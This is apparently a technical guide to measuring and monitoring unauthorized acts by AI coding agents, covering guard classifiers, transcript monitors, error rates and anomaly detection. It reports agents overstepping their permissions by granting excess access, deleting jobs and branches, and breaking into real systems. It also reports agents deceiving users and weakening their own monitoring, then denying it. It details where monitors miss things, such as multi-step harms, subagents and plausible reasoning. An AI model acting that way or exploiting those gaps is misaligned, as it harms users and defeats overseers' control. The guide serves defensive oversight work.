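| Publish an internal report on a public code-sharing site | No | No | Guard | Not at all | 6 | Near-miss |
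| Kill processes across 2,000 pods | Very probably not | No | Guard | With effort | 8 | Near-miss |
| Grant full control of a cloud account | No | No | Guard | Easily, if noticed | 6 | Near-miss |
| Delete remote branches | No | Yes | Nothing | Only from a copy | 5 | Incident, or near-miss if a copy existed |
| Upload an engineer's GitHub token to an internal cluster | No | Yes | Nothing | Easily, by revoking it | 5 | Near-miss, unless someone misused it |
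| Change the structure of a production database | No | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 7 | Unknown |

In the report case, the user wanted the report on an internal drive, and when the upload failed, the agent tried to put it on a public site. After the refusal, the user was asked what to do next. For the other two prevented actions, Anthropic says only that the agent found a safer path or checked with the user, so the field for what happened after the refusal stays incomplete.

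In the cloud case, the user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. The user had authorized the task, but not that much access. The severity is debatable because the grant would have caused harm only if someone had misused it or made a mistake with it before anyone noticed. A rating of 10 would describe the worst case, while 6 is a guess at the likely one.

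The token is harder to classify. It stayed inside the company, which suggests a near-miss by luck, but some security teams count any exposed credential as harm in itself. Either classification works if the operator records it and applies it consistently. The database case can't be classified, because Anthropic says agents attempted these changes but doesn't say whether any succeeded. A change that succeeded and damaged data would be a sentinel event.

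Another example, which Anthropic adapted from the same log, is a borderline case. A user said "cancel my job". The agent looked at the jobs on the cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The guard blocks deletions based on such guesses because the job might belong to somebody else. If the guess was right, though, the refusal interrupted the user needlessly and looks like a false alarm.

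It is better to code this as a near-miss whether or not the guess was right, because the agent had not established whose job it was, and the next guess made in the same way could be wrong. This rule counts some acts that users would have welcomed. If coders also note whether the target was correct, the operator can calculate the rate with and without the correct guesses.

### Right outcomes without the required check

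*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026), a paper from IBM, describes an automated search for cases like this, in which an agent skipped a required check and still reached the correct result. In its main example, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a flight and says the booking was made that morning. The airline gives refunds within 24 hours of booking. The customer happens to be telling the truth, but the agent cancels the flight without opening the reservation to check.

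The method works on finished trajectories, in four steps:

1. A language model translates the airline's written policies into short programs, each of which checks whether a particular state-changing call is allowed.
2. For every state-changing call in the trajectory, the software runs the corresponding checks again.
3. When a check needs to look something up, such as the booking date, the software searches the agent's earlier calls for that lookup, or for any other that returned the same information.
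4. If it finds none, and the final state of the database is correct, the run counts as a near-miss.

Six models each attempted 50 airline tasks four times, for 200 runs per model. Near-misses occurred in 8% to 17% of the runs that contained at least one state-changing call. GPT5-chat had the highest rate, with 17 near-misses in 98 such runs. As a share of all 200 runs, the range is 4% to 8.5%. Runs with a state-changing call are the better denominator, because an agent that changes nothing cannot have this kind of near-miss.

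This denominator is imperfect. Qwen2.5-72b made state-changing calls in 144 runs, far more than any other model, often because it was too accommodating to the customer. The extra calls lowered its near-miss rate to about 8%, even though it failed the most tasks. GPT5-chat had the lowest rate of outright policy violations (12%) but the highest rate of near-misses, so an operator who counted only violations would have ranked it the most careful of the six models.

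The count also depends heavily on which model writes the search code. One of the researchers read about 400 runs by hand and found near-misses in 7%. Code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched these labels exactly, while code written by GPT5.1-Codex flagged 17% to 20% of runs, mostly incorrectly. An operator who changed the code-writing model between two quarters could see the count more than double without any change in the agent. Claude Sonnet 4's exact match is based on fewer than 30 true near-misses and one person's labels.

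The method suits agents that follow written procedures, such as those in banking or travel. It can't find acts that no policy covers, so it would have missed the attempt to publish an internal report unless someone had already written a rule about where reports may go. It also needs suitable lookup tools, and the team had to add two to the airline test.

### Which boundary the agent crossed

Coding an act as unauthorized leaves open what kind of limit the agent exceeded. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, distinguish four boundaries:

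- data, when an agent reads information that the task does not entitle it to;
- tool, when it uses a capability beyond those permitted;
- scope, when it does more than the user asked;
- time, when it carries on or makes new plans after the work should have ended.

For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email crosses the data boundary by searching a manager's mailbox for useful background. The oversized cloud role in Anthropic's cases is most naturally classified as a scope violation. Cao and colleagues also label each act with the reason it was wrong. The agent may have used data for a purpose other than the one it was given for, collected more than it needed, broken an explicit ban, or taken a risky step that a reasonable professional would have confirmed first.

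The term "authorization drift" describes an agent exceeding its authority within a single run. An agent that does this in half of its runs every month shows no behavioral drift, because the rate hasn't changed.

In a test of 13 models on 648 tasks, each with an adequate permitted route and a tempting shortcut, the more capable models crossed a boundary in 43% to 61% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 57% of its runs, crossing the data boundary in 45% and each of the other three in 13% to 15%. The percentages for the four boundaries add up to more than 57% because one run can cross several. The shortcuts were usually unnecessary, since for 86% of the tasks at least one run succeeded without crossing any boundary.

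These rates are weak evidence about ordinary deployments. The researchers kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took a shortcut, so they selected tasks on which agents misbehave. A person audited 20 of the tasks and found the permitted route workable in only 70%. The researchers also matched violations against a list written in advance, which would miss a shortcut that nobody anticipated.

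An operator should record task success alongside the events, because a drop in unauthorized acts may only mean that the agent is getting less done. Llama 4 Maverick crossed a boundary in only 3% of runs, but it completed 27% of its tasks. When the researchers made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B plan its work before acting, violations fell from 61% to 8% of runs, but success among the runs without a violation also fell, from 94% to 23%.

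### Overreach and deception

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, scores each case for overreach and for deception. The scores grade how hard an agent would be to oversee, whereas most severity scales grade the damage.

Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended limits. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives examples such as breaking out of a sandbox (an isolated test environment) or using resources the agent was not meant to have. Deception covers the steps an agent took to avoid detection, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence. Each score falls into one of four tiers, based on the oversight needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier is for agents that stay within the task's bounds, and the highest is for those that resist an active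 investigation or an attempt to shut them down. A model then places each incident within its tier by how hard it would have been for a person to achieve the same overreach or discover the deception.

Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents.

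The two scores capture something that a damage scale misses. The attempted mass kill could have done a lot of damage, but it would probably rank low for deception, since nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the agent hid it. An agent that lies about a failed test may cause almost no damage, but the lie undermines the reports its operator relies on. A deception score is therefore a good eighth field. METR's condition that the agent acted knowingly is less suitable for routine counting, because it would exclude the branches deleted after a misread instruction and because reviewers often can't tell from a log what an agent understood.

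Public catalogues, including METR's, cannot show how often agents misbehave. METR chose 18 of its cases as the most interesting of more than 100 instances of cheating in its own tests. Another 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, a number that reflects Anthropic's openness more than its models' behavior. Kumar and colleagues' registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, of which 87 did real harm. That share is probably so high because near-misses seldom become public.

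A coarser scale may be enough for policymakers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* gives a group of recent agent incidents a single rating, Level 2 on a warning scale that starts at 0. A group rating can convey urgency, but it can't show whether an individual agent has changed.

### One event or ten

If a guard refuses a command and the agent sends it nine more times, this should count as one event with ten attempts. The agent is pursuing a single unauthorized act, and a count of ten would partly measure how many retries the software permits. Anthropic's guard, for instance, stops the agent or calls in the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Raising these limits would produce more blocked actions from the same agent. The number of attempts is still useful to record, because an increase in retries may be a sign of drift in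 how the agent responds to refusals.

A workable rule is to count all attempts at the same act on the same target within one run as one event. A new event begins when the agent turns to a different target, crosses a different boundary, or tries again after a person has said no. For example, an agent whose deployment fails a safety check might try three times to skip the check, then search configuration files for someone else's access token. That counts as two events: a bypass with three attempts and a search for credentials.

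The number of things affected should not change the event count either. An agent can kill 2,000 processes with one command or with 2,000, and Anthropic's guard treats several chained commands as one action. The severity field should record the scale of the damage.

Public registries have the same problem with duplicate reports. Kumar and colleagues started with 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. They give a whole campaign one record, no matter how many malicious files it involved. They record a vulnerability and its later exploitation separately only if the exploitation has its own source and raises a separate question of harm.

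For failed runs, *AgentRx* (2026) stores an ordered list of failures and marks one as critical. An analyst can then count all the failures or one per run. The difference can be large, since affected runs in the study by Jha and colleagues averaged two unsafe behaviors of medium or high severity.

### Calls, runs and tasks

The share of runs with at least one event is easy to explain but depends on how long the runs are. If an agent oversteps with probability $p$ on each call, independently of the others, the chance that a run of $n$ calls contains at least one event is

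$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each call independently has a probability $p = 0.001$ of producing an event, about 2% of 20-call runs and 18% of 200-call runs will contain at least one. If users give an agent longer jobs, the share of affected runs therefore rises even when the event rate per call stays the same.

Counting per call avoids this, but an agent that reads more files before it acts makes more calls, which lowers its rate per call without making it safer. State-changing calls are a better denominator for destructive acts, but not for snooping, which involves only reading.

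Counting per task is the least stable option, because the result depends on how many times each task is run. Cao and colleagues ran each task four times. A Mistral model crossed a boundary in 25% of runs, but it did so at least once in 40% of tasks.

For destructive acts, an operator can track the number of events per 1,000 state-changing calls. As a check, the operator can also track the share of runs with at least one such event, among runs of similar length. Events within a run are rarely independent, because one refusal can lead to several workarounds, so statistical tests for drift should use the run as the unit of analysis.

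Published figures often give only one of these. According to Anthropic, the guard refused at least once in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, an Anthropic customer. That figure doesn't show how many refusals each session had or how many were correct.

### Agreement between coders

Two people who code the same trajectories should reach the same results. Raw agreement exaggerates how well they do, because near-misses are rare and coders can agree on most cases by answering "no" every time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

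$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two coders read 100 flagged cases. Both call 4 of them near-misses, each calls another 3 near-misses that the other rejects, and both reject the remaining 90. They agree on 94%, but chance alone would give about 87%, so kappa is only 0.54. They disagree on more of the possible near-misses than they agree on.

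Coders can agree much more closely after training. Two annotators working with Al Hasan and Biswas first coded 100 bug reports together, then reached kappas of 0.93 and 1.00 against the lead author's codes on test sets of 30 and 39 reports.

Severity is harder to agree on than the type of act. After a first blind check, Jha and colleagues completely rewrote their guidance on severity. In the final check, experts and the grading model agreed on 96.5% of behavior labels and 89.2% of severity ratings. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.963 for behavior and 0.822 for severity.

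Causes are even harder to label consistently. In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students labeled 50 unsafe runs. Their labels matched the benchmark's about 85% of the time for the source of the risk and the kind of harm, but only 60% to 72% of the time for how the agent had failed. A coding scheme for routine counts should therefore describe what happened and leave causes to the investigation.

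Agreement between reviewers means little if they have seen each other's labels. In the registry by Kumar and colleagues, the second reviewer could see the existing labels, so the team rightly reports no agreement statistic. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports kappas of 0.78 to 0.94 for failed runs of coding agents, but a model drafted the labels before two people independently reviewed them, so some of the agreement may come from the shared draft.

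Coders should also not see the guard's verdict, because knowing that the guard blocked an act makes it look unauthorized. Hiding the date and the model version helps too, since a reviewer who expects a new model to be worse may grade it more harshly. An operator can also keep a fixed set of old trajectories and have them coded again whenever the guidance, the reviewers or the grading model changes. If the count for that set rises, the coding caused the rise, because the trajectories are the same.

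## Guards and transcript monitors

Coders will usually never see an unauthorized act that both the guard and the transcript monitor miss, so errors by the guard and monitor carry over into any count of near-misses.

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented guard. Anthropic published its design and error rates in March 2026. It built the mode for people who approved permission prompts without reading them or had switched the prompts off.

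### How auto mode handles a tool call

Most tool calls never reach auto mode's classifier. The software allows tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and applies any allow rules the user has written. It ignores rules broad enough to permit any code, such as one allowing every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check. The agent can also edit files inside the project folder without a check, because the user can review those edits in version control.

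The classifier handles everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder. In the March version it was Claude Sonnet 4.6, with fixed instructions and more than twenty default rules about what to block. It first answers only yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the call, the call runs. Otherwise, the model receives the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and the second answer decides. Reasoning takes more time and compute, so the classifier uses it only for calls that look suspicious.

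The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It removed the results because web pages and files can contain hostile instructions. Adding both back made the classifier worse at catching real oversteps. With the tool calls alone, the classifier missed the fewest oversteps but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. With the chosen inputs, it can't determine whether the agent looked up or invented a job name, such as "abc123", that the user never mentioned.

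When auto mode refuses a call, it returns the refusal to the agent as the call's result, with the reason and an instruction to find a safer path in good faith. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry and doesn't end the session. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, auto mode hands over to the user, or ends the process if there is no user, as in a scheduled job.

Agents that delegate work to other agents need extra checks. A subagent receives its instructions from the agent that started it, and the classifier would treat those instructions as the user's own, so everything the subagent did would look authorized. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the agent delegates it. It also reviews the subagent's actions when the subagent returns its work, but by then it can only attach a warning.

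### Error rates by stage

Anthropic tested the first stage alone and then both stages together. The first row of the table shows the share of calls the guard wrongly blocked, and the other two rows show the share of bad acts it missed.

| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real oversteps: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
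| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release calls the first stage flagged, so it reduces false alarms but adds misses. Among the 10,000 calls, it cut mistaken blocks from about 850 to 40. It also released roughly one in nine of the real oversteps the first stage had caught.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier would treat this as approval to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

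The 17% miss rate is rough because it rests on only 52 cases, and the true rate for such acts could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. All 52 are also oversteps that an employee refused or a later review flagged. The classifier may well miss more of the oversteps that nobody noticed, which the test leaves out. The 0.4% looks more solid, though the share of refusals that are correct also depends on how rare real oversteps are.

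### Why an independent test found 81%

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) reported a miss rate of 81%, almost five times Anthropic's figure. They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as deleting old branches, cancelling cluster jobs and restarting services. Each request had a definite set of permitted targets, but the wording was often vague. For example, a user asks the agent to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where other tickets have jobs with very similar names.

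Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through the requests in isolated containers with auto mode on, and attempted 253 actions that would change something. A model then judged whether each action stayed within the permitted targets. A person checked 50 of these judgments and agreed with 44.

The guard let through 115 of 142 unsafe actions. But 51 of those were edits to files inside the project folder, which auto mode doesn't check. The test environments kept their lists of jobs and stored objects in such files, so the researchers counted editing a list as equivalent to running the corresponding command. Real clusters seldom keep their live state in a project file, so this part of the result is probably due largely to the test setup.

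Excluding those edits, the classifier missed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it checked, or 70%. It also blocked 22 of 69 harmless ones, or 32%. Both rates are far worse than Anthropic's, most likely because the cases were harder. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, while most of the 10,000 calls by Anthropic's employees were presumably routine. The classifier also couldn't read the tool results, which might have shown which jobs belonged to whom.

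Ji and colleagues say their rates aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's. The 17% is the better guide for everyday coding, but an operator should expect a rate closer to 70% for a vague request on a system full of other people's jobs.

The guard blocked 35% of harmless actions when a request concerned a high-impact target, such as a production queue, compared with 9% for low-impact targets. Its miss rate fell only from 88% for low-impact targets to 75% for high-impact ones. The number of refusals could therefore rise substantially when an agent moves from development to production work, even if its behavior stays the same.

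### Changes since March

On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 later made it the built-in default on every plan.

Anthropic also gave the classifier more information. Before a push to a code repository, the classifier now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, it receives the repository's status. These additions restore some of the context the March design removed. Sending code or secrets to an outside service is now in a category the classifier should never approve, so a user who wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

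Some of these changes followed a two-week exercise with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into real coding trajectories. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. These rates don't show that the 17% has improved, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and openly malicious acts are probably easier to recognize than overeager ones.

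Evidence from real use is encouraging but weak. Anthropic graded flagged sessions for severity and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the guard works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against recent Claude models with no guard.

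Updates like these can also change the number of refusals. If a rule about data sharing takes effect in August and refusals rise in September, the rule may well have caused the increase. Logs should therefore record which version of the guard made each decision.

Vorwerck's *Running auto mode in production* (2026) reports that Gusto's figure of refusals in about 10% of sessions comes from one team's own analysis, and treats it as evidence that the classifier is useful. The figure may be evidence of that, but at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with only 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of a mistaken refusal. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, did find that the refusals he saw made sense. But he leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when his work touches production systems, so a count of auto mode's refusals would omit some of the riskiest sessions.

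### OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described a transcript monitor for the coding agents its staff use. It ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking and received the full conversation, including the agent's tool calls and visible reasoning. The monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and most of the rest came from custom or local setups. More serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. By then the agent had acted, so the monitor could only limit damage.

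The monitor sorted cases by severity, with the highest level reserved for rare and serious forms of misalignment, such as coherent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a plan of its own. The technology news site SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that no real conversation reached that level in five months and tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, and many of those came from OpenAI staff testing the monitor.

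Moderate alerts occurred in at most about one trajectory in 10,000, and in fewer when the tests are excluded. Most of what the monitor found was agents being too eager to complete a task. In one odder case, an automated process had asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent began to reply with destructive commands for the supposed user to run.

The low alert rate is less reassuring because OpenAI did not publish how many bad trajectories the monitor missed. OpenAI did say that the monitor flagged every case employees had reported separately, as well as some they had not. Catching the reported cases is a fairly easy test, because employees, like hospital staff, may report only a small part of what goes wrong.

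Critics also objected that OpenAI was using its latest model to check that same model's work, because the monitor might have the same blind spots or fail to report itself. A member of OpenAI's team accepted the concern and replied that the company ran several monitors, including older models, on every trajectory.

### From a million flags to fifty trajectories

Anthropic has a similar system for its own staff's agents and has published more about its errors. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes two monitors, both running on Claude Opus 4.6 at the time. The first reads the agent's output, including its reasoning, in every exchange from the most common agent software. The second reads both the prompt and the output, but covers only a quarter of the exchanges in which the agent takes an action, plus everything the first monitor flags. Most sessions contain many actions, so this sample still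 includes exchanges from most sessions.

Each monitor flags about 1% of ordinary internal traffic, which is far too much for people to read. A second stage discards common false alarms (about 95% of the second monitor's flags) and summarizes the rest. Researchers then read around 50 trajectories a week.

The second monitor flagged every synthetic transcript showing dangerous or scheming behavior, but only five of seven real internal transcripts that staff had picked out for recklessness or security risk. Seven cases are too few to prove much, but the gap is a reason to distrust recall figures based only on synthetic examples. Anthropic also planted five transcripts from an internal exercise in a day's traffic, and four made it through the second stage.

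In two real incidents, Claude Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of cluster jobs. The monitor's first stage flagged both, but the second stage discarded them, probably because Anthropic had designed it to look for behavior that could lead to catastrophe. An operator tracking drift would want to count such deletions, either by counting flagged events before they reach a filter like this one or by building a separate filter for ordinary oversteps.

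People can discard correct flags as well. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that reviewers of the company's training environments dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in use longer than they should have been. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

### How to instruct a monitor

A transcript monitor is usually a general-purpose model with a long prompt, and the wording of the prompt affects the scores. Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026) tested a prompt of about 281 lines by removing one part at a time. Three models used each version to rate the severity of 1,094 coding-agent trajectories from 1 to 10. The trajectories covered five kinds of failure: exposed credentials, exposed personal data, ignored instructions, unwanted deletions, and broader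 safety and security problems.

With the full prompt, the models' ratings differed from the reference ratings by 0.98 points on average. The table shows how much each removal added to this error. Changes smaller than about 0.04 could be noise.

| Part removed | Added error, in points |
|---|---|
| Written step-by-step reasoning | 0.254 |
| Scale explaining each score from 1 to 10 | 0.084 |
| Worked example | 0.045 |
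| Definition of the failure | −0.008 |
| Lists of acceptable and unacceptable acts | −0.028 |

Making the model write out its reasoning in a set order mattered most. When the prompt lacked this structure, turning on the models' built-in reasoning recovered most of the loss, but not all. Lists of acceptable and unacceptable acts did no better than telling the model to use its judgment.

If a prompt has to be shorter, rewriting it tersely works better than deleting sections. Condensing the prompt to 45% of its original length added 0.044 to the error, while deleting sections to reach a similar length added 0.16 to 0.19.

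Without the scale, the models still ranked the trajectories in almost the same order of severity, but their scores moved further from the reference. An operator who tracks drift by counting trajectories rated 7 or higher could therefore see the count change after a prompt edit, even if the agent and trajectories stayed the same.

The monitors were also more accurate on some failures than others. Their average error was 0.62 points for unwanted deletions but 1.36 for the broad safety category, which includes acts beyond the agent's authority. The larger error makes drift in that category harder to track.

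Apollo acknowledges a circularity in the study. The reference ratings came from a larger system of models that used the same 1-to-10 scale, so a prompt without the scale was likely to agree with them less. This problem affects the finding about written reasoning less. An earlier Apollo Research study, *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), compared 16 models as monitors on coding sessions into which Apollo had inserted failures. Planted failures are convenient for testing monitors, but the lower recall on Anthropic's real transcripts suggests that they may overstate how well a monitor performs.

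### Searching old logs

Some events are discovered only when someone searches old transcripts for them. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The scan found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

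Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts. The agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found these in August while assembling records for METR, and they included a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed since January.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs, many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and logs from subagents. Reading them all with a capable model would have been very expensive, so Anthropic first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. This left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

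Finding all four again is a useful check, though a modest one, because the people who designed the search knew what those four looked like. The search also wasn't meant to count milder cases. The first pass worked because contact with the internet leaves recognizable text in a log. But when an agent deletes the wrong person's job, the command looks like any other deletion, so an operator searching for that kind of overstep would have to send far more of the log to a model.

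The fourth incident was missing from the July results because its transcript was not in the set Anthropic scanned, so a better classifier wouldn't have helped. Operators who expect to search their logs need an inventory of where all their trajectories are, including those that outside testers hold.

### What developers added after July

Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts afterward. In August the company added a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such calls before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. This is much stricter than auto mode, which prompts the agent to try another way. Anthropic also extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its frontier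 models.

OpenAI had its own incidents that summer, including the attack on Hugging Face. Its monitoring had focused on internal use of its most advanced models and on its largest training runs. In August, OpenAI announced that it would extend monitoring of visible reasoning beyond these. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the expansion adds 20% computing overhead during development.

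By October, the single monitor from March had become a series of layers, which OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists in order. The first is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal numerical activity instead of its text. Next come a model that reviews the case, an agent that investigates it, a further automated investigation, and a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. It also audits current traffic, which is particularly valuable because the audits can find bad trajectories that no layer flagged. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a combination of blocking safeguards and monitoring that runs from training to public release.

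An agent also must not be able to disable or weaken its monitor. None of the agents in METR's 44 cases effectively disabled one. But ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that some of its agents had weakened internal monitoring systems while carrying out tasks. One of the agents later denied doing so. If an agent can change its own monitoring, a drop in alerts may result from tampering.

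### Before or after the act

The three kinds of check differ mainly in how soon they work and how much they can take into account.

| | Guard | Transcript monitor | Log search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the call runs | Usually minutes to hours later | Weeks or months later |
| Context | In auto mode, mainly the user's messages and the agent's calls | Often the whole trajectory, with results and reasoning | Anything the operator has stored |
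| Cost | A short delay and some extra computing on each checked call | A model reads long records, or a sample of them | A cheap filter over everything, then a model on the remainder |
| Main weakness | Harm that emerges only over several steps | The act has already happened | Nothing outside the search set can turn up |

A guard has to be fast and cheap because the agent waits for it. Apollo Research's real-time product uses two tiers, much as auto mode does. *Announcing Watcher Live* describes one configuration in which a small model rates the severity of each call and sends those rated 6 or higher to a stronger model for a decision. A cheaper configuration raises the first threshold to 7 and uses a less expensive second model, which Apollo says makes it slightly less accurate. An operator who switches to the cheaper configuration will probably also change the number of blocked actions.

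The guard's narrow scope matters more as agents work for longer. OpenAI describes a model that, on long tasks, took steps that each looked acceptable but together led to an outcome nobody would have approved. The company paused the model's internal deployment and rebuilt its safeguards to check whole trajectories as well as single actions. A transcript monitor can more easily recognize such a sequence if it reads enough of the run, but it can still miss the pattern if it reads only a sample of separate exchanges.

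Anthropic compared the two approaches by running its auto mode classifier and its offline monitor, which by then used Claude Opus 4.8, on the first three of its cybersecurity incidents.

| Incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 uploads a malicious package to a public software repository | 66% | Would probably have missed it, with about 1% of actions flagged |
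| Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a real company that shares a name with its fictional target | 55% | Would have caught it, with about 50% of actions flagged during the attack |
| An internal research model breaks into other organizations' systems | 7% | Would have caught it, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

Neither check would have been enough alone. Auto mode had instructions not to block the intended steps of a security exercise, and the research model's run looked unusually similar to a normal one, which may explain the 7%. The blocked shares also don't show what would have happened after a block. In a few reruns, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking once auto mode had blocked it, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again.

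The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the agent's reasoning, which repeatedly described the environment as simulated. When Anthropic hid the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. This supports the decision to withhold the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier. However, the research model is a counterexample, because its reasoning was the only part of the record that revealed the harm.

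An operator could run the monitor twice, once with the agent's reasoning and once without, and have someone read the cases where the verdicts differ. The run without the reasoning will probably become more important, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable signal of what a model is doing.

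## Finding anomalous tool calls

Anomaly detection checks whether an agent's behavior is usual for that agent, while a guard or transcript monitor evaluates what a tool call does. Anomaly detection therefore needs neither a written rule nor the agent's reasoning. The operator summarizes past runs in a baseline, then flags new runs that are improbable under it.

### What goes into a baseline

A baseline can cover which tools an agent calls, in what order, with which arguments and destinations, how often and for whom. For example, the baseline for a hypothetical shop's customer service agent might show that the agent has 20 tools and nearly always looks up the customer before opening an order. It might also show that refunds stay under $200, emails go to the address on the order, a typical run has three or four calls, and only the returns team asks for refunds.

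*LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis research, describes the usual procedure: split the log into sessions, convert each session into a form a program can compare, and compute a score. The log needs cleaning first. *IDE-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, removed duplicate runs and favored runs without infrastructure errors before counting which tool followed which. The operator also has to choose a level of detail, because labeling every command "shell" makes listing files look the same as deleting them.

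*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) builds a baseline from both the order of tool calls and their arguments. One of its test agents sends patients to hospital departments. From normal runs, the software learns that the agent looks up symptoms before it recommends a department, and a language model summarizes which symptoms lead to which department. An anomalous run might recommend a department before the lookup, or follow the usual order but send a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, which doesn't fit the symptoms. The software needs only the tools' inputs and outputs, which a network gateway can record.

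### Baselines and written rules

A rule against sending customer data outside the company applies however often the agent does it, whereas a baseline flags the act only if it is unusual. But a baseline can flag acts that nobody thought to write a rule against.

Rules that check one call at a time can also miss a violation that builds up over several permitted steps (*Securing Agentic AI*, 2026). Another weakness is that permission rules match the text of a command, which doesn't show why the agent issued it (*EPISTEME*, 2026). This second weakness affects baselines just as much.

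*From Noise to Signal* (2026) compared detection methods on security logs from individual computers, using 51 anomalous scenarios and 24 normal ones. A rule-based tool found 16 of the anomalous scenarios and raised one false alarm. A conventional anomaly detector found 13 and raised none, while the best language model found 45 and raised two. The sample is small and these weren't agent logs, but the results show that a detector can raise few alerts because it misses most anomalies.

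An operator can also use a baseline to block actions. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a guard that blocks any action inconsistent with known legitimate runs. This stops some new attacks before they do damage, but it could also stop legitimate work that the agent hasn't done before.

### Surprisal, worked in full

One simple method scores a run by how improbable each call is, given the call before it. Let $c(a,b)$ be the number of times call $b$ followed call $a$ in the reference period, $c(a)$ the number of times anything followed $a$, and $V$ the number of tools. The estimated probability is

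$$P(b \mid a) = \frac{c(a,b) + 1}{c(a) + V}.$$

Adding one to each count, called smoothing, prevents a pair of calls that has never occurred from having probability zero and an infinite score. Suppose the shop's agent opened an order 980 times and followed this with a refund 499 times. With 20 tools, the probability of a refund after opening an order is (499 + 1)/(980 + 20), or 0.5. A tool that has never followed an opened order gets 1/1,000, or 0.001.

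The score of a run with $n$ calls is its average surprisal:

$$S = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(\text{call}_i \mid \text{call}_{i-1}),$$

where a start marker stands in for the call before the first one. An ordinary refund has transitions of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, so its score is (0.51 + 0.36 + 0.69)/3 = 0.52. If the agent exports the customer list instead of issuing the refund, the last probability becomes 0.001, and the score is (0.51 + 0.36 + 6.91)/3 = 2.59.

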